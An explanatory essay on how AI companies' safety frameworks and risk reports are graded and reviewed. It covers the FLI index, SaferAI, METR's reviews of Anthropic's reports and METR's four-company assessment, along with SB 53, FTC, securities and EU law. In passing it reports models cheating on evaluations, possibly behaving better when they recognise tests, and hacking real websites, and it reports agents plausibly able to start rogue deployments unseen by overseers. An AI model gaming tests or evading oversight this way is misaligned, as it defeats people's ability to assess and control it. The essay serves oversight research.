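The institute publishes the average grades and some of the reviewers' comments, but keeps individual grades confidential. If four reviewers all give a company's framework a C, the average is 2.0. The average is also 2.0 if two give it an A because it is detailed and two give it an F because the company can abandon it at will. Readers would interpret these results very differently, but they can't distinguish them from the average alone.

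The reviewers appear to have disagreed about the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. One reviewer could treat the lack of information as a failure and another as mildly reassuring.

The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places imply, because one reviewer can noticeably change them. If one of four reviewers in a domain changes a grade by one letter, the domain score shifts by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. That would be enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart. Closing the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would take more than nine such changes.

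Confidentiality may let a professor grade a company more honestly, because its managers can't see who gave it a failing grade. The institute could still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the graders.

Stelling and colleagues are more open about their scoring. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that thinks it deserved 50% instead of 25% can find the sentence it disputes. One researcher did the first scoring for three of the dimensions and another for the fourth. Two more reviewed the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't show whether people outside SaferAI would have given the same ones.

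### Credit for documents

Stelling and colleagues grade only developers' documents, so a company can break its promises without losing points. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They add that xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in an earlier draft of the framework. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

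The Index depends less on companies' promises, because its Risk Assessment domain covers tests that companies have run and its Current Harms domain includes benchmark results and lawsuits. Reviewers also lowered some governance grades because of what companies did. For example, they marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its whistleblowing policy was reasonable.

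Even so, most of the institute's evidence comes from the companies. Its staff can't verify most of what the companies say and have to assume official reports are truthful. The institute leaves out security against model theft, one of the most important safeguards, because companies rarely publish details about it.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing seem particularly questionable. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. This is defensible because answering is a form of disclosure, but a company can lose marks for declining to help the institute grade it. The other covers endorsement of an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. This indicator measures a policy position, since a company could oppose a prohibition and still run excellent tests.

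The grades also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute says its evidence for the Winter 2025 edition ended on 8 November 2025 and missed new models from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Summer 2026 grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or anything the companies have changed since.

### Graders who campaign

The Future of Life Institute chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but several have taken public positions on AI policy. Its website describes Sneha Revanur as the founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for ethical regulation of AI. David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and when the new grades came out he called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Others have different backgrounds, such as Robert Trager, who joined the panel for this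 edition and advises both governments and industry leaders.

The institute wants stricter rules. In a Los Angeles Times story carried by Magzter, its president, Max Tegmark, called AI the only American industry making powerful technology that was "completely unregulated". He was exaggerating, because California's governor had already signed SB 53.

People who study a danger closely are more likely to campaign about it, so excluding campaigners would also exclude much of the relevant expertise. Campaigners' views are more likely to lower all the grades than to change which company comes first, because a reviewer who wants AI development to slow down has an obvious reason to grade the whole industry harshly but less reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI. The institute could test for this by giving the same evidence to a second panel of people with no position on AI policy, such as aviation safety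 engineers and insurers.

SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It helped G42 write its safety framework and then ranked that framework third out of 12, above Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues disclose the conflict. The high score may be deserved, because advisers who know the criteria can help a company meet them, but G42's rank needs confirmation from graders who didn't help write the framework.

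### What the companies say

Few companies have publicly disputed their grades. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework wasn't suited to how it develops AI models (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Tegmark replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company had not answered the survey.

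Mistral's objection has some merit. One indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once users have their own copy. Like Mistral, the three Chinese companies release open models and finished in the bottom half. But a company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy or test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Such tests arguably matter more for open models, because the developer can't recall a model after releasing it. Mistral also promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not done so.

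## What have outside reviewers found when they checked a company's own risk report?

An outside reviewer can judge a company's unpublished evidence if the company shares it, which graders who work from published documents can't do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed three documents in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe.

For each main claim in a report, METR assesses whether the company has given enough information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself agrees. It also labels each issue minor, significant or critical. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, while a critical one would make METR disagree with the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the three reviews and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time. By the third review, however,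 it agreed largely because of evidence that wasn't in Anthropic's report.

### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for obligations its safety framework might later impose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded for the company that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would act on their own, against their makers' intentions, in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls this sabotage risk, which excludes misuse, such as a person using a model to make a weapon.

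The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its argument rested on three claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably conceal what it was doing during them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research, and argued that each added little risk.

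METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says the reviewers received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell short of a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not withheld any information a researcher would consider essential. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

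These questions exposed a mistake that no one could have caught from the published version of the report alone. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

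METR found the evidence strong enough to support the conclusion. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without this being obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that recognising tests hadn't made the model behave better in them. METR couldn't verify some of what it was told, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) acknowledges that the company edited the text in response to the reviews. For example, at METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information about the differences between models it had redacted.

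### The Claude Opus 4.6 report of early 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic (2026) explained that showing a model was below the company's threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, again concluding that the risk was very low but not negligible.

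METR saw the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of another internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts all five redactions, most of which protected commercial information, though METR thought Anthropic could publish part of one with little downside.

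METR agreed with the conclusion but had two major objections. One was that Anthropic's tests for bad intentions might not be sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise them as tests. METR knew of several kinds of misbehaviour, none severe, that made it suspect the tests had missed others. For instance, while measuring how long a task each model could handle, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 attempts and Opus 4.5 in five. METR had changed its methods between the two models, so the comparison is rough.

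METR also objected that Anthropic offered very little evidence of the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR dropped several objections as a result. METR withdrew or softened others because of what Anthropic told it privately. For example, METR had questioned an improvement in the model's willingness to help with safety research because Anthropic hadn't explained the cause. METR withdrew the point after Anthropic explained the cause in private correspondence, so readers can't judge the explanation for themselves.

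The private exchanges didn't always help Anthropic. It told METR about flaws in one of its experiments. The flaws probably meant the model was less capable at the task than reported. The disclosure was mildly reassuring about the model, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

### A survey of 16 employees

A second document from the same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), relied even more on the survey. The report covers several kinds of danger, but METR reviewed only the section on automated research and development. Anthropic's concern there is that AI able to do research without people could speed up progress in AI and in dangerous technologies so much that no one could manage it.

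Anthropic treated AI research, the field it knows best, as an early warning for all other fields. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, and wasn't close to doing so, because the model couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It therefore concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Most of its automated tests no longer helped to show that Opus 4.6 was far from automating AI research, because Anthropic's models had reached the top of the tests' scales, so the company asked its staff.

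The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

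METR (2026) pointed out that this summary was inaccurate because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. The numbers barely change, but the mistake matters because readers can't see the survey and have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

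A more serious fault is that the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low, even with a full set of answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 20% chance, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though 20% is far from very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

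METR also doubted that staff could answer the question accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had led it to conclude that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical that employees who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might achieve.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, one of Anthropic's safety levels, and employees read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee could easily infer which answer the company expected. METR rated this a minor issue and said that stating a survey's purpose isn't improper in itself.

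It gave the same rating to the follow-up messages, which went only to people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up with only this group could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. If two of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood the threshold, nobody would have found out.

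METR considered the small sample another minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and all had said no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still plausibly have disagreed (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). A bigger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't make the respondents better judges or offer them a lower answer.

METR also found significant gaps in the argument around the survey. AI doesn't have to replace researchers completely to speed up research dangerously. Progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also hadn't shown that AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous kinds of biology. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted an explicit argument.

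### Why METR still agreed that the risk was very low

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't automate research in the key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had done so. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. METR found this material helpful but insufficient without the outside evidence.

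So Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but its published assessment was inadequate.

The outside evidence also has limits. Months of uneventful public use can't help a company decide whether to release a model, and waiting to see what happens would be the wrong test for a dangerous one. A lack of public reports is also less informative about what happens inside Anthropic, where automated AI research would be likely to appear early. METR saw some results of the company's internal monitoring for acceleration from such automation, but the public has only a summary.

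METR updated the review on the assumption that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, to match the survey's wording. These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not improve the survey.

| Document | Significant issues dropped after revisions or expected revisions | Significant issues remaining | Did the report's own evidence support its conclusion? |
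|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | At least 3 | 3 | Yes, with some overconfidence |
| Opus 4.6 report | 2 | 6 | Partly; some supporting claims were weak |
| Section on automated research | 1 | 4 | No |

The counts come from METR's lists and don't measure quality precisely, since the documents differ in length and the last row covers a single section. But the answers in the final column fit Anthropic's admission that more capable models are harder to clear. In 2025 Anthropic could point to long tasks that Opus 4 plainly failed, while by 2026 it was asking employees for their opinions.

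The reviews also take time. METR began reviewing the automated-research section on 6 March and finished both versions of its review on 27 April, 52 days later. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR had to specify that neither the report nor the review applied to it.

### When the outsider builds the assessment

In all three reviews, METR responded to a case Anthropic had written about dangers it had selected. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead chose the question, gathered evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reached its own conclusion about the AI agents those companies used internally.

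METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without people's knowledge or permission. It considered whether agents had the means to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would leave them an opportunity.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their confidential information could be made public, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes for accuracy.

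METR concluded that, in February and March 2026, internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make those deployments very robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months as models improved, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This sounds more alarming than the "very low" risk METR had accepted for Opus 4.6 at about the same time, but the two findings are compatible because a small rogue deployment that staff could shut down isn't a catastrophe. Still, who frames the question strongly affects what readers learn. Anthropic reported that disaster was unlikely, while METR reported that a limited loss of control was already plausible at the leading companies.

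METR says it gave up some control to get this access. Before approving the use of its information, any company could have left the project without the public finding out. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were lost this way. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

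METR itself says the reason is that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader commenting under the summary argues more bluntly that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak or irrelevant criticism can be good editing. But outsiders can't check how often METR's decisions about what to leave out favoured a company.

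### How independent are the reviews?

Anthropic had more control over METR's three reviews of its reports than companies had over METR's four-company report. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic checked all three reviews before publication. It asked for no changes to the pilot review or the May 2026 review. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said the change didn't affect its main conclusions.

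Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It didn't use the right, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one had never appeared. The four-company project lacked this protection. Even so, a reviewer who knows that the company could block the whole review may soften its wording. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redacting sensitive information.

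In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises better terms for the reviews the policy requires. Reviewers would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how Anthropic had treated them. They would see almost everything, since the company could withhold only what it needed to for legal reasons.

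Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult its board and, since April 2026, get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its mission. This is better than leaving the choice to the managers whose work is under review. But the trust can only approve or reject Anthropic's choice, so a company that wanted an easy review could keep proposing sympathetic candidates.

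The policy has stricter rules about money. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also forbids close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. It doesn't specify who pays for the work. It says that reviewers shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which wouldn't clearly exclude a consultancy that earned 90% of its income from AI developers. A ban on fees wouldn't solve the problem METR describes, because an unpaid reviewer still needs the company to invite it back.

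Anthropic doesn't have to commission a review of every report. Its policy requires one if the trust asks, though that review may be private. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it has revised the definition more than once in 2026. In July it specified that the threshold isn't met if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to identify runaway acceleration, but the change also makes a compulsory review less likely unless the trust asks for one.

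An unfavourable review wouldn't automatically delay anything. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The chief executive and another senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They receive any outside comments available by then, but they don't have to wait for comments or follow them. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

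Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances. For instance, if it had a significant lead with a highly capable model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. A critical review would be awkward for a company claiming to have such an argument, but Anthropic would still decide whether the argument was strong enough. So far, outside reviewers have been able to embarrass the company and improve its documents, but not to stop it from releasing a model.

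### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report was the first in which the company raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the estimate went from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than anything it had released and that it didn't plan to release.

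This would have been a good report for an outsider to check. The trust had been able to request an external review since April but didn't do so for this report, according to both thezvi's long blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report did include a critique by Claude, which had some value because it raised at least one of the same concerns as the blogger, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and therefore not an independent reviewer.

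Without outside access, readers have to depend on what Anthropic chose to disclose. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, had already warned in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the risk reports make the company more transparent but still largely rely on self-reporting. To his surprise, thezvi found the August report valuable because it revealed several embarrassing mistakes that the company could have kept quiet.

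Some of the arguments impressed thezvi less. Anthropic relied partly on the assumption that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He objected that the monitoring had missed 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access during a test, including three in which the model hacked real websites. Anthropic found them only when the incidents at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. This is a strong objection to the claim that staff would notice a problem promptly. But he was working from the public text and acknowledged that many of the claims were hard for an outsider to evaluate, whereas METR could have asked to see the monitoring results.

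A reviewer could also have examined Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in the August report that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but didn't meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old threshold. The new wording may have good scientific reasons, but a company that relaxes a limit as its models approach it should expect an independent reviewer to ask for them.

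The evidence on automated research seems to have become more informative since the survey. According to thezvi, the report gave scores for how well each model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, with Model 2 at 62.8% and Mythos Preview at 54.8%. Readers can see a trend in these scores that they would not have seen in the survey's answers, but no outside reviewer has confirmed that the test measures what Anthropic thinks it does.

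### Embedding evaluators in the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, which could fix some of these problems. An evaluator with that access could have suggested a lower answer option while Anthropic was designing its staff survey. They could also examine a model while the company was still deciding whether to use it, so they wouldn't have to rely on months of public use.

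Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale before the pledges, when one of its employees took the initiative to arrange an embedded red-teaming exercise by METR at the company. METR used some of the findings in its four-company report. The pledges would make such access a standing arrangement.

In early October 2026 the pledges were less than four weeks old, and a promise of access doesn't resolve the issues that limited METR's earlier work. Evaluators would need the right to publish a critical conclusion without the company's approval, and the public would need to know if a company ended the arrangement early. Someone other than the company should choose the evaluators, or at least be able to replace them. Working alongside a company's staff every day also creates friendships and loyalties. Anthropic's current conflict-of-interest rules would cover these only if they became close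 personal relationships, such as dating or sharing a home.

The companies would also have to say what happens when an evaluator objects. They could, for example, agree to postpone a release until they had answered the objection in writing, with the board making the final decision. Without an agreement like this, an embedded evaluator could find a serious flaw in a risk assessment the week before a launch and have no power to delay it.

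## What does the law require of risk statements and assessments, and has it been enforced?

An outside reviewer can criticize a company's risk assessment, but only a government or a court can make the company act on the criticism. Some laws limit what a company may say about risk, and others require it to assess the risk and disclose part of the result. A company that meets every assessment requirement could still break the law through something it says in an interview.

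Legislators have written several laws specifically for frontier AI since 2024. American officials have nevertheless relied mainly on older laws against deceiving consumers.

### What California forbids developers to say

According to the text in AGORA, California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead people about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

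The ban covers exaggeration as well as downplaying. An executive who told customers that the company's model could design a pandemic virus, knowing that it had failed every relevant test, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "statement", so the term could cover a remark on a podcast as well as a sentence in a system card, provided the executive was speaking for the company.

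A large developer that breaks the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million. An analysis published by the California State Assembly lists the reduction among the amendments, along with the good-faith exception. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must obey the ban but doesn't face this fine.

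### One reassuring sentence

Suppose the invented company whose safeguards stop only 80% of would-be attackers has revenue of $2 billion. The attorney general sues after the company's chief executive tells an interviewer, "Our safeguards stop anyone from using our new model to make a biological weapon."

He would have to show that the company trained the model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which should be clear from its records. He would also have to show that the sentence concerns catastrophic risk as the law defines it, which includes expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. But the law excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form, so the company could argue that the attackers who got past its safeguards learned only what they could have found in a library.

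This claim would be easy to prove false, because "stop anyone" is incompatible with a 20% failure rate. "Our safeguards are strong" would be much harder to disprove, since people can reasonably disagree about whether 80% is strong. The attorney general would also have to show that the false claim was material. SB 53 doesn't define "material", but courts in other areas of law usually ask whether the information would matter to a reasonable person making a decision. A categorical claim about bioweapons probably would, but a general statement like "We care deeply about safety" probably wouldn't.

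Most of the dispute would be about the exception, which requires both good faith and reasonableness. The outcome would depend on what the chief executive knew.

| What the chief executive knew | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her staff had told her the figure was 80% | No | No | Violation |
| A careful outside test had wrongly found no way past the safeguards | Yes | Probably | Excused |
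| She believed it but had never asked about tests | Yes | Probably not | Violation |
| She had seen one test in which all 30 attacks failed | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on the judge |

In the last case, attackers could still succeed almost 10% of the time, so the test doesn't support the claim to "stop anyone". A prosecutor could call a statistician to explain this. The reasonableness requirement is therefore the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a sound assessment, though it applies only after the company has made a claim. A court would also have to decide whose good faith counts, because the company's safety team may have known the true figure even if its chief executive didn't.

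The attorney general would need internal records and witnesses to prove any of this. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years. It also prohibits retaliation against employees who manage the risk of serious incidents and report violations to the attorney general. If a dismissed employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A press officer who knew the sentence was false would not have this protection, although an older state whistleblower law might protect them.

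### Deceiving consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in any business. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

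This standard is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because an executive's sincerity is no defence. If a developer advertised its model as "proven safe" after two days of weak testing, the FTC could object even if everyone at the company believed the claim. But the FTC protects people as consumers, a role that fits claims about how a product behaves better than an executive's forecast that superintelligence won't kill anyone, which has no obvious connection to a purchase.

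State laws resemble the federal one. The Florida Attorney General (2026) used Florida's to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The state treats OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as marketing, and contrasts it with cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves or helped mass shooters. To make Altman personally liable, the state alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. The alleged harms are not catastrophic risks, but a prosecutor could also compare an assurance about catastrophic risk with the company's record. This would be harder with an assurance as vague as "core to our mission", which is difficult to prove false.

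### Opinions in a share prospectus

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Selling shares to the public also exposes a company to the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue if the offering's registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. Investors don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

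However, much of what companies write about AI risk is opinion. The US Supreme Court decided how the Act applies to statements of opinion in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, if a company says it believes its conduct is legal, investors would expect it to have consulted a lawyer.

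Suppose a developer states in its prospectus, "We believe our models pose a very low risk of catastrophe", and the main evidence is a staff survey in which the lowest possible answer was "less than 50%". A reasonable investor would probably assume that the company had evidence that could distinguish a very low risk from a 40% risk. Omitting how the survey worked could therefore be misleading, even if every director believed the conclusion, so the law comes close to testing whether the assessment itself is adequate.

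Investors would struggle to use the ruling against Anthropic. The Court said that they must read an opinion in context, including any warnings around it, and Anthropic warned of catastrophic and existential risks in its filing. The ruling also concerned registration statements, not interviews. An investor would need to have bought the shares and lost money, and the company could reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the price to fall. The main effect may be that companies describe risks more gloomily in prospectuses than in speeches, since a broad warning protects a company from lawsuits whether or not its leaders think disaster is likely.

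### What California requires of an assessment

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures it takes in response, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses the thresholds. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

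When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but the law does not require it to involve any.

SB 53 does not require the evidence in a risk assessment to support its conclusion. A company complies if it follows its own framework and honestly summarises its evidence, even if that evidence is a survey that proves very little. Anthropic's February report on automated research, which METR judged inadequate on the report's own evidence, illustrates this. Compliance therefore depends on whether an assessment exists, whether the company followed its own rules and whether it told the truth about both.

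New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It gives regulators more information sooner but doesn't set a standard for a good assessment.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised, which a reader of published documents might never notice. But an audit of whether a company followed its framework would not show whether the framework was adequate, so a developer that had promised only to ask its staff for their opinions could pass every year.

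### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to testing quality. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

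A signatory must analyse each serious risk by gathering existing evidence, testing the model, modelling how harm could occur and estimating its likelihood and severity. The tests must be scientifically rigorous, and the testers must make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, so 30 half-hearted trials would not be enough.

The company must also set acceptance criteria in advance. It defines measurable levels of risk, usually based on what a model can do, explains why risk below a certain level is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin. If a model fails the criteria, the company must reduce the risk before releasing it. The company sends the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which describes the whole assessment and must justify the decision to go ahead.

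Independent outsiders normally have to evaluate the model too. A company can skip this for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. It can also skip this if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. The second exemption is understandable while few organisations can do the work, but it gives a company little reason to help more of them develop. The company also makes the initial decision about whether an applicant is qualified.

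The company still writes its own acceptance criteria, but unlike in California, it has to justify them to an authority that can disagree. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request information from providers, evaluate their models and impose fines. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. But Model Reports and answers to information requests are largely confidential, so outsiders may not find out whether the Commission is enforcing the rules strictly until it fines a provider.

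### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

Altman had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards at this level against a model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said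 it had clarified the meaning in the system card published with the model.

OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this ability. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A model could do this under a programmer's supervision without being autonomous in OpenAI's sense, so the two descriptions don't contradict each other. But OpenAI's claim depended heavily on its own definition and measurement of autonomy.

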